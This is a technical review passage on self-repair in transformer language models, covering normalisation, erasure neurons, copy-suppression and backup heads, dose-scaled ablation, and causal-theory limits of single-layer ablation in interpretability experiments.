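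Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. For each head's top 2% of tokens, they added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLPs, and attributed the rest of the self-repair to normalisation. They divided that remainder by the head's direct effect, limited the result for each token to between 0 and 100%, and averaged the results.

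They describe the number as a rough indication, and it is rough because the cap that removes extreme values also counts every negative value as zero. Two tokens with values of +60% and −60% average to zero, but after capping they average to 30%. In one place they call the figure a share of self-repair, but the calculation they describe supports reading it as a share of the direct effect. For a head with a direct effect of 1.0 and self-repair of 0.6, 30% of the direct effect is 0.3, or half of the self-repair, while 30% of the self-repair is 0.18.

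Other experiments confirm that the rescaling can be large, but they don't show how much of self-repair it explains. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models to run without any normalisation, which made their predictions slightly worse. For every head in the original GPT-2 small, they compared the direct effect at a fixed σ with the direct effect when σ was recalculated without the head's output. The two differed by an average of 49% of the effect's size. In the version without normalisation, they were identical. The 49% average includes differences in both directions and covers all heads, many of which have only tiny effects on most tokens, so it doesn't measure repair.

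Two studies from 2026 found that normalisation explained little of the response in other components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) removed the three name-mover heads from GPT-2 small on the IOI task, and the margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The backup heads became more important after the removal, and about 80% of that increase remained with the normalisation frozen at its original values. Freezing the backup heads' outputs at their original values lowered the margin by a further 0.57, so without their response the drop would have been about three times as large.

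Ahmad and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging whether statements are true. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. But they reversed the signal in one or two neurons instead of deleting it, which need not make the stream smaller. They also measured how other components changed, while Rushing and Nanda measured how much of the logit came back. Because of these differences, the 4.5% does not contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%.

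### MLP neurons that stop erasing a signal

Self-repair can also happen when a later component was cancelling part of the removed component's output. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the right token's logit, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Together they add 0.3. The head's direct effect is 1.0, but removing the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Self-repair is therefore 0.7, even though no other component has replaced the head's contribution. McGrath and colleagues called the original subtraction erasure, and Rushing and Nanda call the loss of that subtraction anti-erasure.

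McGrath and colleagues observed erasure in whole MLPs, and Rushing and Nanda traced it to individual neurons. They removed head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, which feeds into the final MLP. For each of the tokens on which that MLP repaired the most, they found the neuron with the largest repair. In most cases this neuron had lowered the right token's score in the undisturbed run and lowered it less after the removal. The MLP as a whole nearly always raised the score, so erasure by some of its neurons would not have been visible in its total direct effect.

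A few neurons can account for a lot of the repair. Each MLP in Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, and in over 40% of the cases tested, the most helpful neuron in the final MLP made up for at least 10% of the direct effect of head 30.8. But which neurons help changes with the text. For head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens.

Picking out the largest of thousands of changes on every token will always make a few neurons look important. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge part of this problem, estimating that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer change by small amounts that mostly cancel, so the contributions of the neurons that repair the most can add up to more than the total repair. In Llama-7B, only the top repairing neuron was an eraser on average. Release of erasure is therefore one of several repair mechanisms in these MLPs.

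Some cancellation of this kind happens even when no layer is removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the contributions of neighbouring layers in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. At that cosine, if two neighbouring contributions have the same length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first.

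To test whether one layer's output caused the next layer to oppose it, Patrawala and colleagues scaled that output up or down before the next layer received it. The opposition grew and shrank almost in proportion. When they removed the output, the next layer sometimes wrote in the same direction as the removed output, most strongly in early layers.

This cancellation can explain only part of the self-repair in late layers, though. It was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model that showed it, and it was absent in GPT-2, where self-repair is well documented. Patrawala and colleagues also measured the angles between the layers' whole contributions, and two layers can oppose each other in directions that don't affect the answer's score.

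### Less repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured all of these sources of repair together on the IOI task. They removed the heads that find the right name and raise its score, as the name movers do in GPT-2 small. They then divided the self-repair into four parts:

- *Less suppression.* Copy-suppression heads lower the score of a name that earlier heads have already promoted, as the negative name movers do in GPT-2 small. When that promotion weakens, they subtract less.
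- *Other heads.* This is the net change in the direct effects of all remaining heads.
- *MLPs.* This is the net change in the direct effects of all MLPs.
- *Normalisation.* This is the part of the change in the margin that the direct effects, measured at the original σ, do not account for.

In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten most important heads produced self-repair of 0.97. Of this, 0.32 came from reduced suppression, 0.51 from other heads and MLPs together, and 0.14 from normalisation.

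To compare model sizes, Gupta and colleagues used six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. They chose how much to remove from each model, aiming for a similar loss of direct effect in all six, then measured the result on 2,000 new prompts. With nothing removed, the models' margins were all between about 4 and 5.

| Pythia model | Direct effect removed | Less suppression | Other heads | MLPs | Normalisation | Fall in the margin |
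|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.002 | 0.028 | −0.027 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.476 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.009 | 0.561 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.581 |

The last column is the direct effect removed minus the four kinds of repair. It is negative for the three smallest models, so removing the heads slightly raised the margin. In the larger models, self-repair made up for only 46% of the lost direct effect at 2.8 billion parameters and about 32% at 6.9 and 12 billion.

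The main source of repair also differed between models of similar size. In the 410-million-parameter model it was reduced suppression, while in the 1-billion-parameter model that term was slightly negative and other heads accounted for nearly all the repair. An explanation of self-repair in one model may therefore not hold for a similarly sized model in the same family.

Normalisation made up for between 1% and 15% of the lost direct effect, well below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. Based on the formula, one reason may be that rescaling adds a fixed percentage of the measured quantity, so it adds less to a margin of 4 than to a logit of 10.

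Some evidence from outside this experiment also suggests that repair declines with model size. When Gupta and colleagues damaged the heads by storing their weights at lower precision, the share of the lost direct effect that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest. In the OPT family, it rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion. But the Pythia results in the table look more like a sudden drop between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters than a steady decline, and there is only one trained model at each size. Chinchilla, at 7 billion parameters, restored about 70% at its middle layers, though on a different task and after the loss of whole attention layers. The trend also may not continue in the leading models of 2026, which are far larger than the Pythia and OPT models.

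Net repair can also be small even when the heads respond strongly. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the other heads together restored only 0.071, yet freezing 34 of the heads that had responded most helpfully lowered the margin by a further 0.30. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some heads may respond in opposite directions and partly cancel each other, but they have not tested this.

### Why the last layers are different

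Only later parts of the model can compensate for a removal, so there is less opportunity for repair toward the end. Twelve layers follow layer 24 of Qwen3-4B, the layer that Wen and colleagues singled out, so many later components could compensate for its removal. The attention part of a model's last layer is followed by at most one MLP and then the final normalisation.

McGrath and colleagues found that direct and total effects in Chinchilla disagreed through most of the model but were much more closely related in the late layers. This is consistent with late layers having fewer layers after them to compensate. Removing the last layer of Llama 2 7B may have done so much damage partly because no later layer could compensate.

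Normalisation can hide the loss of a head even when no layers follow it, so the ablation result may still differ from the head's direct effect. In the example with a logit of 10, a 5% reduction in the size of the stream completely hid the removal of a last-layer head. Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing the normalisation or avoiding zero ablation, which tends to change the size of the stream the most. With the normalisation scale σ frozen, removing a head from the last layer of a parallel model such as Pythia changes the logit by exactly the change in the head's direct effect.

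To measure how the model would perform with the head deleted, however, an experimenter needs to leave normalisation running rather than freeze σ, because the model would still rescale its stream without the head. Reporting both results also shows how much rescaling changes the measured effect.

### Whether large effects stay visible

Rushing and Nanda argue that partial self-repair is less of a problem for finding important components than it might seem. Researchers mapping the parts of a model involved in a task mainly need to know which components matter, and usually a few matter far more than the rest. Suppose one head has a direct effect of 2.0 and most others have about 0.1. Even if later components make up for 70% of the large head's loss, removing it still has a net effect of 0.6, six times that of removing one of the others without any repair. McGrath and colleagues make a similar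 point about automated searches, which can still use the effect that remains when compensation is incomplete.

This works less well for components of similar importance. Removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and 60% repair has a net effect of 0.2, so that head will rank below one with a direct effect of 0.25 and no repair. Rushing and Nanda accept that borderline components may be misclassified, and that repair can be complete or even excessive on narrow tasks.

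Gupta and colleagues' results are an example of the second problem. In the three smallest Pythia models, the removed heads had a combined direct effect of nearly 0.8 on a margin of 4 to 5. An experimenter who looked only at the margin after removing them would have concluded that they were useless or slightly harmful. The IOI task is also the kind of narrow, controlled test that researchers prefer for tying a behaviour to particular components.

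## Whether later layers react to damage or were already opposing the removed part

Self-repair could come from two kinds of later component. One contributes nothing until an earlier component is removed, then starts to compensate. The other opposes the earlier component's output all along and stops when that output is removed. An ordinary ablation can't distinguish them because it only compares the model with and without that output.

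Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the margin of the right answer, but removing it lowers the margin by only 0.3 because a later component's contribution rises by 0.7. An experimenter who weakened the head's signal in steps might find any of these patterns in the later component's contribution:

| Signal left | Constant opponent | Spare part with a threshold | Spare part that responds gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
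| 100% | −0.700 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | −0.525 | 0 | 0.175 |
| 50% | −0.350 | 0 | 0.350 |
| 25% | −0.175 | 0 | 0.525 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

The component with a threshold stays flat and then jumps, while the other two follow a straight line. A straight line is therefore evidence against a threshold, but to show that a component was already opposing the removed part, the experimenter also needs that component's contribution in the intact model, which is in the top row.

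If the later component compensates only when the head is ablated, the head contributes the full 1.0 in normal operation, and the 0.3 measured by ablation understates its role. If the later component opposes the head on every run, it always cancels 0.7 of what the head writes, so 0.3 accurately measures the head's net contribution.

### Opposition in the intact model

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail a head that opposes earlier heads even when nothing has been removed. Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers in the IOI task, lowers the score of a token that the model is already about to predict and that occurs earlier in the text. When earlier heads promote "Mary", head 10.7 attends back to "Mary" and lowers its score. When the researchers replaced the name movers' contribution to this head's input with a baseline value, the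 head attended about equally to both names. Removing the name movers therefore also weakens the suppression.

Gupta and colleagues measured how much of this suppression is present before any removal. In GPT-2 XL, the copy-suppression heads lower the margin by 0.41 in the intact model, and removing the ten most important name-finding heads releases 0.32 of that. This kind of repair can restore only as much as the heads were suppressing, unless they begin to promote the name. In Pythia-410M the intact suppression is about 1.1, or 25% of the margin. In the 12-billion-parameter model it is only 0.2, or 5%, which is one reason the larger model makes up for less of the damage.

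Smaller models may need this suppression because their middle layers overshoot. In the four smaller Pythia models, the margin computed with the logit lens rises above its final value partway through the network and then falls, while in the two largest it peaks at the output. Gupta and colleagues suggest that suppression corrects the overshoot, and in several models suppression and overshoot grew and shrank at similar times during training. But the overshoot disappears when they compare the right name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the other name in the sentence.

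Opposition in ordinary runs extends beyond a few attention heads. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers tend to write partly against each other in five of seven model families. This tendency develops during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%. Most of the opposition comes from the MLPs, which write against both the previous MLP and the attention output just before them.

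The opposition is also selective. Patrawala and colleagues calculated how a layer of Llama 3.1 8B responds to small changes in its input along the directions in which the previous layer had written most strongly. Where neighbouring layers opposed each other, the responses clustered around −1 and +0.5. A response of −1 means the next layer cancels the change, and +0.5 means it adds half as much again. Most responses were near zero between neighbouring layers that did not oppose each other.

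One layer can erase part of the previous layer's output and strengthen another part. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer cancels those that don't fit the context. For the token "202" in "1,808,202", the candidates might include "hundred", "thousand" and "million". They found more opposition on numbers and punctuation than on common words, and more at later positions in a text. These findings are consistent with the idea, but they did not test it directly.

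### A scale for weakening a signal

Ahmad and colleagues tested how later components respond as a particular signal fades, which neither copy suppression nor neighbouring-layer correction shows. They had instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B judge whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in a single fact. For each model, they used only the pairs it judged correctly, which numbered 478 to 598 across the models, and measured the margin of the right verdict over the wrong one at the position just after "Answer:".

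The study examined individual neurons and similarly small parts of attention heads, each of which writes along one fixed direction. It used the weights alone to select those that raise or lower the scores of words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake". In each model, one or two of the selected neurons, called the core, did much to support the right verdict. Llama's core is a single neuron in layer 18 (all layer numbers in this study count from zero).

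Giving the core neurons the activity they have on the partner statement reduced the margin by 53 to 57%, so the cores strongly influence the verdict but are far from controlling it completely. In Llama, the margin summed over both statements of a pair fell from 7.78 to 3.67. If the core carried the whole difference between a true and a false statement, the swap would have reversed the verdict and taken the sum to −7.78, a drop of 200%. Ahmad and colleagues nevertheless describe the percentage reduction as the share of the total effect that the core carries.

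To weaken the core's signal in steps, the researchers used their dose scale, which runs from +1 for a neuron's normal activity to −1 for its activity on the contrasting prompt. Let a be a core neuron's activity on a prompt and a′ its activity on the partner prompt. Let m be the midpoint (a + a′)/2 and Δ the difference a′ − a. Setting the activity to a value v then gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

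At a dose of 0, the neuron no longer distinguishes the true statement from the false one.

With the core held at a given dose, the researchers then tested each later neuron or direction in turn. They overwrote its activity with its value on the partner prompt, with the core at the matching dose there too, and recorded how much the margin fell. This fall, a total effect, is the later part's contribution E, which is positive if the part supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. The proposed law is a straight line:

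E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part's contribution when the core is neutral, and γ is how strongly the part responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a part with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay.

Neuron 7088 in layer 38 of Gemma's 42 layers is a strong counterweight. Its fitted line has an own value of −0.195 and a γ of −0.653, so in the intact model it contributes −0.195 − 0.653 = −0.848, opposing the right verdict. At dose 0 it contributes −0.195, and at dose −1 it contributes −0.195 + 0.653 = +0.458. The contribution is positive at dose −1 because the core then pushes toward the wrong verdict, and the neuron supports the right one by opposing the core.

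Setting the core to dose 0 by ablation would raise this neuron's contribution by 0.653. That rise would count as compensation, but the neuron would still slightly oppose the right verdict.

### One ablation, many doses

The scale also shows what an ordinary ablation does to a signal. Zero ablation sets v to 0, so its dose is 2m/Δ, which depends on the neuron's activity on both prompts:

| Activity on the prompt | Activity on the partner | m | Δ | Dose from zeroing |
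|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | −4 | −1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.5 | −1 | −7 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 1 | +7 |

If a neuron's activity is 4 on a prompt and 0 on its partner, zeroing the neuron on the first prompt gives a dose of −1, because it sets the activity to exactly the partner's value. If the activities are 4 and 3, zeroing gives a dose of −7, because 0 is far outside the range between them. On the other prompt of that pair, where the activity is 3, zeroing gives a dose of +7, which exaggerates the signal instead of reversing it.

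Zeroing the neuron removes the information that distinguishes the two prompts, since its activity is now the same on both. But it also changes the activity level the prompts had in common, and later parts of the model respond to that change too. The same ablation is therefore a different intervention on each prompt, and an average over many prompts mixes weakened, reversed and exaggerated signals.

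Mean ablation is better centred, with a typical dose close to 0 in a balanced set of prompts, but the dose can be large when a neuron's activity hardly differs between the two prompts in a pair. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in either direction in their true/false data. For the name movers in GPT-2 small, the dose fell outside −1 to +1 on 8% of prompt pairs for head 9.9 and on 40% for head 9.6.

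The effect of resample ablation depends on which prompt supplies the replacement. If the replacement comes from the same true/false task, a prompt with the same answer gives a dose near +1, which changes little, and one with the opposite answer gives a dose near −1. Some of the variation in self-repair between replacements may therefore come from the dose rather than the model.

### How well a straight line fits

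Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative:

| Model | Layers of the core neurons | Fall in the margin after swapping the core | Later directions tested | Reliable slope | Negative slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 52.7% | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28 and 33 | 53.9% | 22 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22 and 24 | 54.9% | 16 | 14 | 9 |
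| Mistral-7B | 19 and 20 | 56.6% | 23 | 19 | 11 |

The 68 directions all respond to the core, but some fit a line poorly. In a stronger test of the law, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses +1, 0 and −1, then compared its predictions with new runs at +½ and −½. The lines explained from 65% (Mistral) to 91% (Llama) of the variance in the new results.

This makes a sharp common threshold unlikely, but the responses curve a little, so a straight line is only an approximation. Joining the measured points with straight segments reduced the squared prediction error to about a quarter of the single line's, and a parabola reduced it to about a sixth. The single line usually fails past dose −1, because the responses level off.

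Each point on these lines is also an average over hundreds of prompts. If a component switched on at a different dose for each prompt, and those thresholds were spread evenly over the range, its average response would still be a straight line. Ruling this out would require separate curves for individual prompts.

A negative slope doesn't establish opposition in the intact model either. In the first table of this section, the constant opponent and the gradual spare part both have a γ of −0.7, but their own values are 0 and 0.7. Their intact contributions, own + γ, are therefore −0.7 and 0, so only the constant opponent opposes the removed part in the intact model.

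By this measure, most of the counterweights already opposed the right verdict in the intact model. The fitted lines for Gemma, Qwen and Mistral give 27 of 34 counterweights a negative contribution. The other seven contributed almost nothing or supported the right verdict. In Llama, six of the 18 counterweights opposed the right verdict, and the contributions of the other 12 were too small to classify with confidence.

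The weights give further evidence that these responses exist before any ablation. Later directions tended to have steeper slopes when their input weights aligned more closely with the core's output, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. However, this alignment can't predict the slope's sign, and it correlates about as strongly with a direction's contribution in the intact model as with the slope's steepness. The same directions also responded in the base versions of the models, so instruction tuning did not create the response.

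The effect of a single counterweight varies greatly. At dose −1, neuron 7088 in Gemma made up for 17% of the lost margin on true statements and 25% on false ones. Llama's strongest counterweight made up for only about 1%.

These results come from one kind of question and one answer position, and the selection favoured directions that write words about truth, so the 52 to 16 split between counterweights and relays may not hold for other directions in the same models. The study also doesn't show how such responses add up over a long answer.

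### Two estimates for normalisation

The 4.5% ceiling for normalisation that Ahmad and colleagues found is a share of the change in one later neuron's contribution, while Rushing and Nanda's 30% is a share of a deleted head's direct effect. The formula behind the 4.5% is

share = (σ/σ′ − 1) × intact contribution / change in contribution

The largest share of a change that rescaling could account for was 4.5%, for neuron 13033 in the last layer of Qwen at dose −7, well beyond the core's natural activity. The neuron contributed −2.86 in the intact model, and its contribution rose by 6.94 after the intervention. The ratio σ/σ′ was 0.890, so rescaling could account for (0.890 − 1) × (−2.86) = 0.315 of that rise. At dose −1, the largest share in any of the three models checked was 0.6%. In half of the cases, rescaling would have moved the contribution in the opposite direction to the observed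 change.

One reason is that swapping in the opposite signal made the residual stream larger for true statements in Gemma and Qwen, whereas deleting a head usually shrinks it.

Rescaling can also restore much of the output while barely changing any single neuron's contribution. If the model divides by a smaller number and everything grows by 5%, a logit of 10 gains 0.5, but a neuron contributing −1 changes by only −0.05. The 4.5% is therefore compatible with the 30%. Ahmad and colleagues say their result does not carry over to deletion, and for that case they recommend repeating the experiment with the normalisation frozen.

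### The case for recruitment

The backup heads in the indirect object identification (IOI) task are the best candidates for components that take over only when others are damaged. Ahmad and colleagues tested them with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core, using 300 pairs of prompts with the two names swapped. Earlier work had linked ten heads in layers 10 and 11 to the task, and seven of these had reliable slopes and followed a nearly straight line.

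All seven slopes were negative. The copy-suppression head 10.7 had the steepest, at −0.89, followed by backup head 11.2 at −0.13. Two other heads hardly responded. Head 11.10 had a curved response that became nearly straight when the researchers also held head 10.7 fixed, so it had probably been responding partly through that head.

From these results Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the reported backup is the release of a response already active in the intact model. This describes head 10.7 well, but not the other six. One of them, head 10.0, is a name mover that raises the right name's score in the intact model. The other five are backup heads, a group whose effect was already positive before removal and rose from 0.57 to 1.68 afterwards in Gong and colleagues' experiment. These heads contribute more as the name movers contribute less, but they don't oppose the right name in the intact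 model. They are closer to a backup that is already partly active and responds gradually.

Gupta and colleagues found another difference between backup and copy-suppression heads. Besides removing the name-finding heads completely, they made a path cut, which removed those heads' output only from the input of selected later heads. Under this cut, the copy-suppression heads subtracted less, as expected if they respond directly to that output. The backup heads contributed more after the full removal, but under the path cut their contribution hardly changed or fell slightly.

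Losing the direct input is therefore not enough to produce the backup heads' response, which seems to depend on changes that the full removal causes elsewhere in the model. This is evidence against the idea that these heads directly oppose the removed signal, but it doesn't show that they have a threshold. When Gupta and colleagues removed the first ten name-finding heads of Pythia-410M one at a time, the backup response grew as more heads were removed, while copy suppression declined almost to nothing.

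The two kinds of response can also substitute for each other. In Pythia-1B, removing name-finding heads with a combined direct effect of 0.795 left the margin 0.226 above normal. Most of the positive response came from a single backup head, but freezing that head at its original output lowered the margin by only 0.10. Freezing the two copy-suppression heads as well left the margin 0.815 below normal, a drop slightly larger than the direct effect of the removed heads.

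A likely explanation is that the backup head normally restores enough promotion of the right name to keep the copy-suppression heads active. When the backup head is frozen, those heads have less promotion to suppress, so they subtract less, which masks the effect of freezing it. Freezing only the backup head would have led an experimenter to conclude that it did little, and removing only the original heads would have led to the same conclusion about them.

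Removing two sources of a signal together is another way to look for backup components, since one that responds only when both are gone would react much more to the joint removal than to either removal alone. Ahmad and colleagues compared changing one core neuron with changing both. In Mistral, at low doses, the later opposing components responded more to the joint change than to the two single changes combined. The researchers attribute this excess to the signal that the unchanged core neuron still carries during a single change, but a backup component with a threshold could also produce it. In Gemma, however, the joint response at dose −1 was 0.43, slightly less than the sum of the separate responses, 0.34 and 0.13.

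None of these experiments has isolated a component that is idle in the intact model and switches on at a particular level of damage. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out such a component. Their search covered only directions that write words about truth, and the straight line holds only within the core's natural range of activity. Zero ablation can push a neuron well outside that range, where a later component might respond as it never does in normal use.

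## Necessity: why removing one layer can miss its part in the result

Imagine that an experimenter deletes layer 24 of Qwen3-4B and prompt injections succeed as often as before. The natural conclusion is that the layer plays no part in them. For any layer A, with the logit margin as the measure, the reasoning has three premises:

1. In the intact model, A was active and the margin was 3.
2. With A gone, the margin is still 3.
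3. If A had helped to produce the margin, removing A would have lowered it.

If all three are true, A did not help produce the margin. The first two are measurements, but the third is an assumption about how causes behave, and it fails whenever something else in the model can produce the margin without A.

### Two toy models

Let A and B be two layers, a and b the signals they send toward the answer, and y the resulting logit margin. Removing a layer sets its signal to 0.

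In overdetermination, two or more causes are active and each alone would have produced the result. The simplest case is

y = max(a, b), with a = b = 3

Removing A leaves the margin unchanged at max(0, 3) = 3, and the same is true of removing B. Removing both lowers the margin from 3 to 0.

In preemption, one cause produces the result while another stands ready to produce it if the first fails:

y = a + b, with a = 3, and with b = 0 while A is present but b = 3 once A is gone

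In the intact model, A contributes 3 to the margin and B contributes 0. Removing A raises B's contribution to 3, so the margin again doesn't change. But if the experimenter removes A and freezes B at its intact value of 0, the margin falls to 0.

| Experiment | Cost in the overdetermination model | Cost in the preemption model |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A | 0 | 0 |
| Remove B | 0 | 0 |
| Remove A, freeze B at its intact value | 0 | 3 |
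| Remove A and B | 3 | 3 |

Freezing B reveals A's part in the preemption model because B can then no longer compensate for A's removal. It doesn't do so in the overdetermination model, where B's intact signal is already enough for the full margin, and only joint ablation shows that the two layers matter. Joint ablation lowers the margin by 3 in the preemption model too, so an experimenter has to run both tests to tell which pattern is present.

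### From the but-for test to actual causation

The third premise is what lawyers call the but-for test, under which A caused the result only if the result would not have happened without A. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) illustrates the test's weakness with a standard example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so her throw fails the test even though it broke the bottle.

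In 1965, the philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed a different criterion, that a cause is at least an INUS condition, which is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. For example, a short circuit can't burn down a house by itself, but it can if there is flammable material nearby and no sprinkler. The short circuit is a necessary part of that combination, even though other combinations could also have burned the house down.

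In the overdetermination model, A qualifies as a cause under Mackie's criterion, although it fails the but-for test. A and the later layers together guarantee a margin of 3, and they would not do so without A. B qualifies for the same reason. In the preemption model, however, B qualifies along with A even though B is an idle backup that did not produce the result, because a working B guarantees the margin whether or not A is present.

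Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation, meaning causation of one particular event, that handles both cases. It has three conditions:

- The candidate cause and the result both occurred.
- Changing the candidate would have prevented the result, possibly with some other variables held at chosen values.
- No smaller part of the candidate meets the first two conditions.

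The versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition differ in the values at which they allow the other variables to be held fixed. The original 2001 version and the updated 2005 version allow values that those variables never actually had, with extra restrictions that rule out idle backups like Billy as causes. Halpern's modified 2015 version allows only their actual values.

Both options correspond to experiments on a model. Freezing B at its intact value while removing A is what the modified version permits. Testing A in a model that already lacks B is a contingency that only the two older versions permit. Halpern's example of overdetermination is a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started. Under the older versions each is a cause, because without the match the fire would have depended on the lightning. Under the modified version, only the pair is a cause and each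 member is part of one. Applied to the toy models, the definitions give these verdicts:

| Definition | Causes in the overdetermination model | Causes in the preemption model |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | None | None |
| Original and updated Halpern-Pearl | A and B, each separately | A |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl | Only A and B together | A |

The choice of version affects what a researcher can claim about one layer. In an overdetermined case, "layer A caused the answer" and "layer A played no part" are both false under the modified version. The first statement is true under the older versions, but it is equally true of layer B, so none of the versions singles out one layer.

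The verdict also depends on how finely the experimenter divides the model. Halpern shows this by adding variables for whether the fire was started by lightning only, by the match only, or by both. In the overdetermination model, the later layer might have one neuron that fires when only A is active, one that fires when only B is active, and one that fires when both are, each adding 3 to the margin. In the intact model, only the last neuron fires. Removing A turns it off and turns on the B-only neuron, so the margin stays the same. If the experimenter freezes the B-only neuron at its intact value of 0, removing A lowers the margin by 3. Freezing can therefore expose overdetermination if the experimenter freezes the right parts of the later computation.

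### How far this applies to language models

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies this literature to interpretability research. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, and argues that ordinary ablation would find the main component but miss the backup unless the main one had already been removed. In the toy model, ordinary ablation misses both, because B replaces all of A's signal. Mueller's description fits a backup that replaces only part of the lost signal, which is the usual case in real models.

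Overdetermination needs a later step that saturates, because signals in the residual stream otherwise add up. Mueller gives the example of two neurons that feed a third whose response has nearly reached its ceiling. With a ceiling of 3 and two signals of 2,

y = min(3, a + b), with a = b = 2

Removing either signal lowers y from 3 to 2, and removing both lowers it to 0. The two separate drops add up to 2 and the joint drop is 3, so the interaction is 1.

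In a case like this, each signal has a visible effect on its own. Mueller argues that the problem still arises when effects are continuous, as in neural networks, rather than all-or-nothing, because researchers usually keep only the components whose effect exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, an automated search would discard both signals in this example, though together they account for the whole margin. The omissions may not be random, since some kinds of information may be stored more redundantly than others.

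Mueller also acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of several components usually add together. The ceiling example is probably a better guide to real models than the version with a maximum.

The third premise can also fail when an earlier layer affects what a later layer does, and the later layer affects the answer, but removing the earlier layer leaves the answer unchanged. For example, suppose a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker survived because of ducking, and ducked because of the boulder, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

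Mueller found an example of this problem in Pythia-70M, which continues numbered lists. An earlier search for parts that affect the model's output had found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no earlier features that contributed to it. Mueller repeated the search, this time measuring effects on that feature's activity instead of on the output. This revealed a chain from features for particular numbers in layer 0, through features for sequences of numbers in layer 1, to features for increasing sequences in layer 2.

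### Joint ablation of the IOI heads

The number of possible joint ablations grows quickly with the number of components. Testing every pair of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small takes 10,296 ablations, and testing every combination of the 36 layers in Qwen3-4B would take about 69 billion. Gong and colleagues reduce the search by starting from a set of components that a researcher already considers important. In their method, conditional co-ablation, they remove that set and look for components that matter more afterwards.

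Their main test case is the IOI experiment in which removing the three name movers lowered a margin of 2.57 by only 0.28, although those heads have a combined direct effect of 2.52. Also removing the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues identified in 2022 gives a very different result:

| Heads removed | Sum of the separate losses | Loss from joint removal |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
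| Eight backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The joint loss for the eleven heads is 1.30, while their separate effects sum to 0.67. The interaction among them is therefore 0.63, almost as large as that sum. For random sets of eleven heads, the joint loss was roughly equal to the sum of the separate effects.

About half of the margin remains even when all eleven heads are removed together, so these heads don't fully explain it. When only the name movers are removed, the direct contribution of the other 133 heads rises by 1.17, slightly more than the eight backups' contribution does. Part of this rise comes from heads that had been lowering the correct name's score.

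### Scoring a component by how much its importance grows

To rank the candidates, Gong and colleagues ablate each one twice, first in the intact model and then in the model without the chosen set S. The score of a candidate u is

score(u) = E(effect of u without S) − E(effect of u in the intact model)

An effect here is a list of changes, one for the logit of each token in the vocabulary. E measures the size of that list:

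E(v) = average over prompts of Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

where vᵢ is the change in the logit of token i, pᵢ is the probability that the intact model gives to that token, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. E is therefore a weighted variance. It is zero when every logit shifts by the same amount, since that leaves the probabilities unchanged. The experimenter doesn't need to know the right answer.

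A component that is equally important in both conditions scores zero, while a backup scores above zero because its effect grows. Gong and colleagues also prove that the change in a candidate's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with the removed set, including those that involve three or more components. For the 141 candidate heads on the IOI task, the method takes 283 evaluations. Measuring every interaction between a candidate and a single name mover would take 567 and would miss interactions among more components.

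The score grows in both toy models because removing A has no effect while B is present but reduces the result by 3 once B is gone. A high score therefore indicates redundancy, but distinguishing preemption from overdetermination still requires a freezing experiment.

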